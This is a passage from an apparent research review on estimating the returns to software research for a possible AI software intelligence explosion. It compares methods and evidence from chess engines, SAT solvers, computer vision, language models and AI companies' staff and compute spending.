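This is a serious problem for the formula A · T, which assumes that a software improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Suppose the loss of an LSTM falls in proportion to T^(−a) and that of a transformer in proportion to T^(−b), with b larger than a. To match a transformer trained with compute T, the LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(b/a). The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which is proportional to

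T^(b/a − 1)

The advantage therefore rises with T, so no single number can represent A. If b is 25% larger than a, each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage by a factor of 1.8. With compute growing 4.1× a year, measured software efficiency would grow by about 40% a year even if nobody invented anything new. An economist who fitted the Jones model to this record would attribute the growth to research effort and overestimate r.

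The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

### What happens when compute stops growing

Cunningham and his co-authors use an extreme case to show what scale dependence could do to a software intelligence explosion. Let C be capability, and replace C = A · T with

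C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now help only as long as A is below T. Beyond that point the algorithms are too advanced for the available compute.

| A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute (T) fixed at 100, the first tenfold improvement in the algorithms raises capability tenfold, but further improvements have no effect because capability cannot exceed T², or 10,000. If compute then doubles, capability quadruples, because the larger training run can also use better algorithms that already existed.

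In this world, the historical record of C / T, the usual measure of software efficiency, would show no sign of a problem. Once A is above T, C / T equals T, so if compute grew fourfold every year, measured software efficiency would also grow smoothly, fourfold every year. It would stop growing on the day that compute stopped growing.

Nobody claims that real algorithms are this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the record might look scale-dependent even if software could improve on fixed compute. AI companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a small training run. A company with a fixed stock of chips might look for those instead. The slow progress at small scale doesn't refute this, since the best-funded researchers weren't aiming for it, but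 the argument shows only that such algorithms might exist. Frontier developers have never had to work for years without more compute, so there is no record of what they would find.

The experimental evidence has gaps as well. Ho objects that the LSTM scaling experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, but the extrapolation goes to 10^22 or beyond. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the two scale-dependent changes would still make up most of the gain if the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller. But they warn that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

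Published models can't settle whether the gains depend on scale. In the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, equations whose exponents change over time fitted almost as well as the preferred one. The study estimates a gain of about 7× from the transformer, compared with 352× in the experiments at similar compute. Its estimate may be lower partly because its steady yearly trend absorbs some of the transformer's contribution. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain the recent past, when, as Ho points out, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

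### Better algorithms or better data

Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for the progress that compute does not explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models. The scaling-law method can't separate better data from better algorithms, because either one can let a model learn more from each page, which raises d.

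Patel and Han tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative published model design and a representative public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest pair was GPT-2's design with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was OLMo-2 with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers had trained a classifier to pick out useful pages. Loss isn't comparable across texts, so they scored every model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

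At 10^19 operations, the newer data alone made training 12 times more compute-efficient over the six years, or 1.51× per year, and the newer model design alone made it 3.7 times more efficient, or 1.24× per year. Both together gave 15×, or 1.57× per year, which is barely more than data alone. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so they overlap a lot when measured in compute saved. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent based on test scores, where adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation.

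Data's three-quarters share in this experiment can't be generalized to all software progress. The models were very small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most when a model has little capacity to store information. Much of the work on model design went into keeping very large training runs stable, which brings no benefit at this scale. The result also depends on the tests used. The Pile, a varied collection that includes court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these English questions, but a coding test might have reversed the order. Gundlach and colleagues report a smaller role for data, citing a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times the compute in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

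Patel and Han propose repeating the experiment at larger scales to see whether the gains from data or from model design grow faster with compute. They would also like to compare training several times on a small, high-quality collection of text with having a model write more text like it. They also suggest comparing what AI companies spend on data with what those companies spend on researchers and compute.

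Most authors measure research effort as researchers and perhaps compute. If a company's software improves because it pays thousands of experts to write examples, the gain appears in g_A but the cost doesn't appear in g_E, which makes the estimate of r too high. Better filtering of a fixed stock of web pages can also bring only limited gains. But AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that much of this filtering work consists of trying something and measuring the result, which AI systems could do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

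### One growth rate for a changing field

In 2024, Ho and colleagues checked whether software efficiency grew steadily, as the shortcut r = g_A / g_E requires. They let the growth rate change once and tried several different years for the change. Progress was faster after each of these years, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they say their data might not show smaller changes. The data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

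Ho estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on difficult science and mathematics tests. These models also use much more compute to answer each question, so part of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. Nobody knows how quickly post-training has improved since. The only published growth rate that Ho found is 3× a year, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explaining its reasoning.

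A single jump of this size can distort a measured rate for years. If software efficiency normally triples each year and a new method adds a one-off gain of 10×, the total gain over two years is 90×. That averages 9.5× a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10×, but the rate would return to 3× the following year. A lasting speed-up could also produce this figure, and Ho thinks progress may really have accelerated in recent years.

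Unreported compute can also be mistaken for software progress. Suppose a developer uses as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, but outsiders know only about the pretraining. The model then appears to have needed half the compute it actually used, so outsiders overestimate its software efficiency by a factor of two. Estimating r also requires measuring software progress and research effort over the same period. Dividing a 10× rate of progress from the reasoning era by the growth of research effort up to 2023 would count the results of the newer research without the people and compute that produced them.

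## Estimates from counts of tests, authors and papers

Nobody records research effort directly, so researchers estimate r from things they can count. Erdil and colleagues counted the tests that developers ran on a chess engine and the authors who published papers in four other areas of software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted papers and added language models to the areas studied. Their central estimates of r are all above 1 except the one for chess, which has by far the best data.

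### Four ways to fit the equation

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It needs only two averages, but it gives no margin of error, and it is sure to be right only on a steady growth path. To see how it does elsewhere, Erdil and colleagues solve the Jones equation over a period of any length. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time gives

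A₂^β − A₁^β = β · θ · ∫ E^λ dt

A₁ and A₂ are software efficiency at the start and end of the period, and the integral is the total of E^λ over the period. If λ is large, the years with the most research dominate this total. The ratio of growth rates is then close to the true r even if growth was uneven, provided that research effort kept rising. If λ is small, years with little research add almost as much to the total as years with a lot, and the ratio can be far from the true r.

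The same equation implies that a full fit needs at least four measurements of A, because the model has three unknowns (λ, β and θ) and each pair of successive measurements supplies one equation. Allowing for random variation requires more measurements.

With a long series of measurements, a researcher can estimate λ and β by linear regression, because taking logs of the Jones equation makes ln g_A a linear function of ln E and ln A. The researcher calculates the growth rate over each short interval and finds the λ and β that fit best. Each interval must be short enough for E to stay nearly constant, but A must also rise in every interval, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. Noisy data often can't meet both conditions. For example, US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression for it.

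Regression also can't separate λ from β on a steady path, and it separates them poorly when A and E rise nearly in step. As a rule of thumb, if the correlation between ln A and ln E is ρ, n observations count as only n · (1 − ρ²) for telling λ and β apart. The US productivity record has 66 usable observations with a correlation of 0.974, so they count as about three. More sophisticated methods have the same difficulty because it comes from the data.

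Maximum likelihood estimation uses a version of the Jones equation that includes chance, and finds the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. Chance can produce small fluctuations, temporary setbacks and sudden jumps. With plenty of data and a good description of chance, this is the most accurate of the four methods. However, the researcher has to choose the description, such as whether everybody doing research at a given moment shares the same luck or each unit of research has its own. Erdil and colleagues found that such choices substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r.

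Erdil and his co-authors applied maximum likelihood to the US productivity data and got the r of about 0.25 mentioned in the first section. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. This is too imprecise to rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If λ were 0, data at least this favourable to an effect would occur about 13% of the time. Anyone who relies on the US estimate of r therefore needs other reasons to believe that this measure of research drives productivity. Erdil and his co-authors say that any serious measure of research effort should pass this test, but that in practice often none does.

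Researchers use Bayesian inference when data are scarce. Before looking at the data, they write down a prior, a probability distribution over λ, β and the other parameters. The calculation then gives more weight to the combinations of parameter values that make the data more probable. This works even with fewer data points than parameters, and it gives a range rather than a single number. But when data are scarce, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can check whether the equation describes the field.

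Bloom, Jones and their co-authors used another method for the US economy, comparing research productivity across decades. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this method biased the US estimate of β by only a few per cent. They still advise against it, because anyone with enough data to use it could use one of the better methods instead.

### Computer chess

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines, and anyone can read and change its code. Developers propose small changes, called patches, and test them on a shared platform called Fishtest. The project also publishes estimates of how much stronger each version is than earlier ones. Researchers therefore have a detailed record of both research effort and progress over more than ten years, which is very rare in software.

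The strength estimates are in Elo points, the units of the rating system for chess players. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% against them. To turn Elo into software efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used the project's own measurements of how much stronger Stockfish becomes when it has more computing time:

gain in efficiency = e^(Elo gain / 143)

By this formula, a version that is 99 points stronger can match the old version with half the computing time, and one that is 300 points stronger needs about an eighth.

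They measured research effort by the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day, as a major contributor to the project had advised. They had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency improved gradually for most of the period but jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. The maximum likelihood model therefore had to allow for sudden jumps.

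| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With a λ of 0.392, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. With a β of 0.476, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 28% if the number of tests stays the same. If AI systems took over this kind of research on fixed compute, progress would slow only gradually, because r is not far below 1.

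The true value of r could be above 1. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so it is about 1.1 standard errors below the threshold of 1, and researchers usually require a gap of about two to call a difference significant. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that r is above 1 is roughly one in eight.

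Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than those for other kinds of software because the data are much better. The number of tests did not closely track efficiency, so λ and β could be estimated separately. Stockfish also passes the statistical test that the US economy fails, since data this favourable to an effect would occur only about 0.4% of the time if λ were 0.

As a further check, Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version in which tests affect progress as under the version with λ = 0, which they regard as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut so that the first part included the jump of 2020, because with an earlier cut the comparison would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow more for large unexpected changes.

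### Why the simple ratio fails for chess

The efficiency of chess software grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate. If these are year-on-year increases instead of continuous rates, the ratio is 2.1, still far above that estimate. Someone with only the two averages would have concluded that chess software was far above the threshold.

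The fitted exponents explain the gap. With r = 0.825, a 23% annual rise in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year, but Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, almost three times as fast. According to the model, the project was still benefiting from a good start, and diminishing returns were reducing that benefit. The fitted equation implies that, at these rates, efficiency growth slows by about 16% a year. The simple ratio instead treats 55% as a rate the project could have kept up indefinitely.

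The maximum likelihood estimate treats the number of tests as a cause of progress, but progress may also affect the number of tests. If developers test more when the engine is improving quickly and lose interest when ideas run out, the fit exaggerates λ, and probably r. If they work harder when progress stalls, the error goes the other way. Economists usually deal with this by finding an "instrument", something that changes the amount of research but has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found nothing suitable.

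The conversion from Elo could also be wrong, because it assumes that a doubling of compute is always worth 99 points. If a doubling is worth fewer points to a stronger engine, each point gained in later years represents a larger gain in efficiency than the formula implies. The formula would then understate later progress, and the estimate of r would be too low.

How much chess can tell us about AI is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against "foom" if AI research is anything like research on chess engines. The daily work is partly similar, since people in both fields try a change, measure the result and keep what helps. Stockfish's efficiency also concerns the compute needed to run the program. The feedback loop E = c · A requires this kind of efficiency, but most AI data don't cover it.

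But a chess engine has one narrow task with fixed rules, so improvements to it might run out sooner than improvements to general-purpose AI. That suggests a higher r for AI than for chess. Testing a patch also takes much less computing power than training a large model, so r could be lower for AI if researchers can't get the computing power their experiments need.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

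For most software, the published record of progress is a single average over many years. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference to study four such fields. Computer vision programs interpret images. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, and efficiency here means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as trucks among delivery routes.

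They measured research effort by counting the different authors with papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The "simple ratio" in the table is g_A / g_E.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
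| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Faster progress doesn't always mean higher returns. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a far higher r, because their number of authors grew by only about 9% a year, while the number in computer vision almost doubled every year.

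All four medians are above 1. For SAT solvers the whole 90% interval is also above 1, contrary to Epoch AI's summary, which says that none of the medians is significantly above 1. But that interval deserves little confidence, because the two-year doubling time for algorithms comes from one sentence in the abstract of a paper on SAT solvers. The sentence says that better algorithms have had at least as much impact as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. If the algorithms had needed four years per doubling, the simple ratio would be 2.1 instead of 4.2. Progress was also much faster on some SAT problems than on others, so no single rate applies to all of them.

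Computer vision and reinforcement learning look like the fields most relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development. Their estimates are for training efficiency and sample efficiency respectively, and neither is quite the right measure of progress. Epoch AI warns that r = 1 is therefore not an exact dividing line for either field.

### What a single growth rate can show

It may seem odd that one growth rate can yield estimates of λ, β and r, with intervals for all three. On its own, it can't. Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate, and measure A and E as multiples of their starting values. Let s be the field's growth rate at the start divided by the steady rate that its research effort could sustain, which is r · g_E. The solution of the Jones equation then becomes

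A^β − 1 = s · (E^λ − 1)

If s = 1, the field was on its steady path from the beginning, the equation reduces to A^β = E^λ, and r is the simple ratio. But s is unknown, and for any positive λ and β, some value of s satisfies the equation exactly. A single pair of totals for A and E therefore can't rule out any positive values of λ and β. It also can't test the model, because every combination fits perfectly.

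The prior narrows the range. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β half-Cauchy priors, each with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. This implies a prior for r with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so before seeing any data they considered r equally likely to be above or below the threshold. They gave s a similar prior, with a small adjustment, so that steady growth is the typical case, because many fields grow steadily.

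The assumption about s has a much larger effect in some fields than in others. The following table gives the values of r from the equation with β set to 1 and without the full model's random variation.

| Growth at the start, relative to the steady rate | r for computer vision | r for linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| One third (s = 1/3) | 1.62 | 2.21 |
| Equal (s = 1) | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Three times (s = 3) | 1.28 | 0.89 |

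Computer vision became about 10,000 times as efficient over the decade, a change so large that the starting point can matter little. Linear programming became only nine times as efficient in 20 years, so much of its record could reflect where the field started. Relative to r, the published intervals are also narrowest for computer vision, and they widen as total progress gets smaller, first for SAT solvers, then reinforcement learning, then linear programming.

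A fast start is realistic, since Stockfish initially improves at nearly three times its steady rate in the chess fit. If the same had been true of computer vision at the start of the decade, its r would still be above 1 in this calculation, but a similar start would put r for linear programming at or below 1. The starting point matters more when β is smaller. With β = 0.5 and s = 3, r for computer vision falls to 1.1.

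Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend heavily on the prior for s. When a field has progressed slowly, for instance, the calculation tends to attribute part of the slowness to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They still prefer Bayesian inference to the simple ratio, which implicitly assumes s = 1 and gives no interval. That preference seems right, but the intervals don't account for the possibility that the prior, the equation or the count of authors is wrong.

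### Papers and language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and added language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in OpenAlex. For language models, they counted the papers that OpenAlex labels as both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They kept the Bayesian method because they again had only one average growth rate for each field. They chose fairly uninformative priors under which exponential growth is the typical outcome.

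Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across the three fields, with the highest for language models. The estimate of 1.2 must therefore be for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The 2024 medians for these two fields were 1.44 and 1.58 respectively, so at least one of them has fallen. Counting papers instead of authors may have caused the drop. If so, r is sensitive to reasonable changes in the input measure.

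Ho and Whitfill write that the 90% interval for language models "exceeds one as well" and that this points towards a software intelligence explosion. The phrase could mean that the whole interval lies above 1 or only that part of it does. Elsewhere they say that their range of estimates straddles the threshold, but there they are describing all three fields together.

In the 2024 results, the lower end of the interval for computer vision was 57% of the median. The same proportion would put the lower end for language models at about 1.1. For reinforcement learning, the lower end was only 29% of the median, which would put the lower end for language models at about 0.6, so it is unsafe to cite the result as showing that r for language models is significantly above 1.

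Even if the whole interval lies above 1, that result depends on papers being a good measure of research effort and on software efficiency having grown at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for constant growth quite weak and suggest that reasoning models may have sped up growth.

### Ideas from other fields

A count of papers on language models leaves out research in other fields that language models benefit from. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. The transformer uses them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision. Counting all computer vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language models, and nobody knows what share to include.

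Economists have the same trouble outside AI. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors explaining that they dropped the falling price of light as a case study because they did not know how to build one series covering all the relevant research. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

Leaving out other fields makes the estimate of r too low if their research has grown more slowly than the research counted, and too high if it has grown faster. Suppose a field's own papers rise from 100 to 1,000 a year while useful papers from other fields rise from 300 to 900. The field's own count grows 10-fold, but the full count grows only 4.75-fold, from 400 to 1,900. Using the full count raises the simple ratio by almost half.

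In a young field, the research that a count leaves out has probably grown more slowly than the research it includes, as it did for chips when the count covered only Intel. The computer vision estimate is an extreme case. It counts only authors whose papers OpenAlex labels as both "computer vision" and "deep learning", and deep learning was still a small subject in 2012. A simple ratio of 1.45 with a nine-month doubling time implies that the number of authors rose almost 600-fold in ten years. People were working on computer vision long before 2012, and some of their ideas must have been useful. If the relevant research had grown only 50-fold, the ratio would be 2.4.

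The same argument applies to counts that cover only AI companies. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic research has grown more slowly than research inside the companies, so including it would raise r. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful because they may not work at the scale of frontier models, in which case leaving academia out does little harm.

### Papers as a measure of effort

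Papers are also an imperfect measure of the work done within a field. Ho and Whitfill see one advantage in counting them, which is that more productive researchers publish more and so get more weight. But papers are a product of research, and the number per researcher can change. If researchers start splitting the same work into more papers, the count grows faster than effort, and the estimate of r is too low. The estimate is too high if companies keep more of their work secret, because the count then grows more slowly than effort.

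Labels can also cause errors. If authors in 2012 avoided the term "deep learning" for work they would describe that way today, the count would start too low and grow too quickly, which again pushes r down.

Omitting experimental compute has the opposite effect, as in the round-number example in the first section. In computer vision, efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of authors about 1.9-fold, so research effort would have needed to grow 2.5-fold a year for the simple ratio to be 1. The difference between 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold annual growth is large over a decade, but it is not implausible, because the field's computing power was also growing quickly.

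Erdil and colleagues's estimates of λ may be a symptom of such missing inputs. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Field | λ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) |
| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |

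Every median estimate of λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. It is the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate each other's work. In chess, where the data can identify λ, the estimate is 0.39.

One possible explanation is that counting authors misses other inputs to research, such as compute. Suppose that compute per author grew so that true research effort rose with the square of the number of authors. A fit to the number of authors would then give twice the true λ and, because β would stay the same, twice the true r.

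The other explanation is that a single growth rate provides almost no information about λ, and half of the prior probability was already above 1. The intervals are so wide that the estimates for all four fields are compatible with the chess value, though the one for SAT solvers only barely is. Ho and Whitfill blame the lack of data and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably accurate.

Even if the ratio r is accurate, the values of λ are not reliable enough to use in a forecast. With computer vision's median r of 1.44, each doubling of efficiency under full automation would take 26% less time than the one before if λ is 1.41, but only 8% less if λ is the value from chess.

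## Estimates from laboratories' staff and compute

Counts of papers and authors leave out the computing power that AI researchers use. An alternative is to measure research effort by what AI companies pay for, mainly staff and compute. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI, and their figures give an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues used rounder figures and got exactly 1. Both are so close to the threshold that a small change in the data would move them across it.

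### Weighting inputs by what companies spend

Staff and compute come in different units, so adding them up requires weights. Let K be experimental compute, L cognitive labour, and ε the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more compute. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, 1% more labour raises it by (1 − ε)%, and research effort grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates:

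g_E = ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L

On a steady growth path, r is therefore

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Assuming that doubling both staff and compute doubles research effort is harmless, because research effort has no natural unit. If doubling both produces less than twice the progress, λ accounts for the difference.

Nobody has measured ε directly, but a company's budget can be used to estimate it. Suppose a company spends $200 million on experimental compute and $100 million on researchers. Then 1% more compute costs $2 million and 1% more staff costs $1 million. If the company has divided its money well, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way, since otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. So 1% more compute must add twice as much research as 1% more staff. The two elasticities add to 1, so ε is two thirds, which is also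 compute's share of the budget.

In symbols, a company that minimizes its costs buys each input until the price is proportional to what one more unit adds to research effort. With prices p_K and p_L,

p_K = μ · ∂E/∂K and p_L = μ · ∂E/∂L

where μ is the same for both. Compute's share of spending is then

p_K·K / (p_K·K + p_L·L) = (∂E/∂K)·K / E = ε

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) separates a company's decision about how much research to do from its choice of the cheapest mix of inputs for that research. The argument requires the company to choose the cheapest mix, but not to do the right amount of research.

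Companies may not choose the cheapest mix. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative, because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth. A company can also know the best mix and be unable to buy it. If chips are so scarce that an extra dollar of compute would add twice as much research as an extra dollar of staff, a company that spends 67% of its budget on compute has an ε of about 0.80 rather than 0.67. The error goes the other way if hiring one more researcher forces the company to raise everyone's pay, because an extra researcher then costs more than the average wage and the wage bill understates how much labour contributes.

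### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

Ho and Whitfill applied the formula to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used these values:

- g_K ≈ 1.3, or growth of 3.7× a year, from OpenAI's annual spending on compute
- g_L ≈ 0.85, or 2.3× a year, from its staff numbers
- g_A ≈ 1.1, or 3× a year, from estimates of training efficiency in language models
- ε ≈ 0.67

Research effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, or about 3.2× a year, and r is 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

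The value of ε is the midpoint of two guesses. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, added the shares that employees receive as pay, and used a broader definition of research spending. The choice between the two hardly affects r:

| Compute share (ε) | g_E | r |
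|---|---|---|
| 0 (staff only) | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| 1 (compute only) | 1.30 | 0.85 |

The shares assigned to labour and compute have little effect on the estimate because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates. They matter much more when AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of compute, because only labour then grows.

The $1 billion in the lower guess is only part of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI reports that the figure was an accounting charge that spread a larger cost over several years. It assumes two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion for 2024, and adds $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models cost only about $0.5 billion,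 which leaves $4.5 billion for all other R&D compute. With $700 million of salaries, compute's share would be 87% and r would be 0.89. But salaries exclude stock compensation, so 87% is probably too high. The budget figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection.

Spending at other companies suggests that a compute share of around 70% is reasonable. Epoch AI breaks down spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, so compute's share was 75%. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year, for a share of 72%. Counting all staff as researchers makes these percentages too low, and including final training runs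 makes them too high. Press reports imply that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers, so compute's share was at least 59%.

### The rate of software progress matters more

Keeping Ho and Whitfill's inputs and changing only the rate of software progress gives a much wider range of r. The 3× row below is a published estimate, but the other results are simple arithmetic. The two lower rates are for pretraining at small and frontier scale, and the highest is Ho's guess for all of training.

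| Software progress per year | g_A | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.0 |

With these inputs, r reaches 1 when software improves by about 3.2× a year. No existing method can distinguish 3.2× from the estimated 3×. Across the 95% interval for that estimate, with the other inputs held fixed, r ranges from 0.5 to 1.6.

Output and input should cover the same years, and some rows meet this requirement better than others. OpenAI's staff and compute figures begin in late 2022, but the first three rates come from models published up to 2023. Even the central estimate of 0.96 therefore divides progress in one period mostly by research effort in another. If research effort grew more slowly before 2022 than after, the true r for the earlier period was higher. The 10× rate fits the dates best, since Ho took reasoning models into account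 when guessing it, but it may include a one-off jump, which would make r too high.

The numerator and denominator also cover different organisations, since the 3× rate comes from many developers' models and the inputs are those of OpenAI alone, which grew unusually fast. Counting one company's inputs probably lowers the estimate of r, as counting only Intel's research did for chips. The distortion should be smaller here, because OpenAI was much larger relative to its field in 2022 than Intel was in 1971.

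### Tripling inputs and tripling efficiency

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise for leading AI companies in general. They assumed that software efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, so that

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The estimates lack data on how companies divide their spending between staff and compute, but the weights on the two inputs don't affect the result because both inputs grow at the same rate.

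The estimate that r is exactly 1 is rounded. The cited estimates of staff growth are Epoch AI's 2× to 3× a year at frontier companies between 2023 and 2025, and a similar range from Whitfill and Wu for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. The cited figure for compute is growth of 3.3× a year in the world's stock of AI chips, which includes chips that serve customers and chips owned by other kinds of company. With that growth rate and a compute share of two thirds, r is 1.07 if staff double each year and 0.95 if they triple.

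The estimates of 0.96 and 1 use the same 3× rate of software progress and overlapping data on staff, and Whitfill worked on both. They therefore don't independently confirm each other.

### Experiments and final training runs

The formula uses the growth of experimental compute, but outsiders can usually estimate only the compute in final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much R&D compute spending went to anything other than these runs. They estimated the cost of each run from the number of operations, the speed of the chips, how busy the developer kept them, and the price of renting them. They compared the total with the company's spending on R&D compute, allowing three months between the spending and the model's release.

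| Company | R&D compute spending | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The other 77% to 90% pays for experiments, model-generated training data, and models the companies never release. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on a guess about the cost of training a single video model, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, the general pattern is hard to doubt, and Cunningham and his co-authors cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

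These percentages are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait between jobs.

The estimate of r depends less on the size of the experimental share than on whether that share changes. Whitfill and Wu built a dataset on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek that covers parts of 2014 to 2024. They estimated each company's research compute in every year as one third of the training compute of its published models, because press reports put OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending at 1:3 in 2024. For years without a major release, they reused the previous year's training compute. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

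The one-third figure looks far too low, because much of what OpenAI called training was not the final training of released models. By Denain and Wu's percentages, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. A constant error wouldn't affect the growth rate. But if the ratio had risen from 3 to 9 over three years, experimental compute would have grown about 0.37 a year faster than training compute. Adding this to Ho and Whitfill's g_K of 1.3 would lower r from 0.96 to 0.79.

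GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who used training compute as a proxy for research inputs would have concluded that those inputs had fallen.

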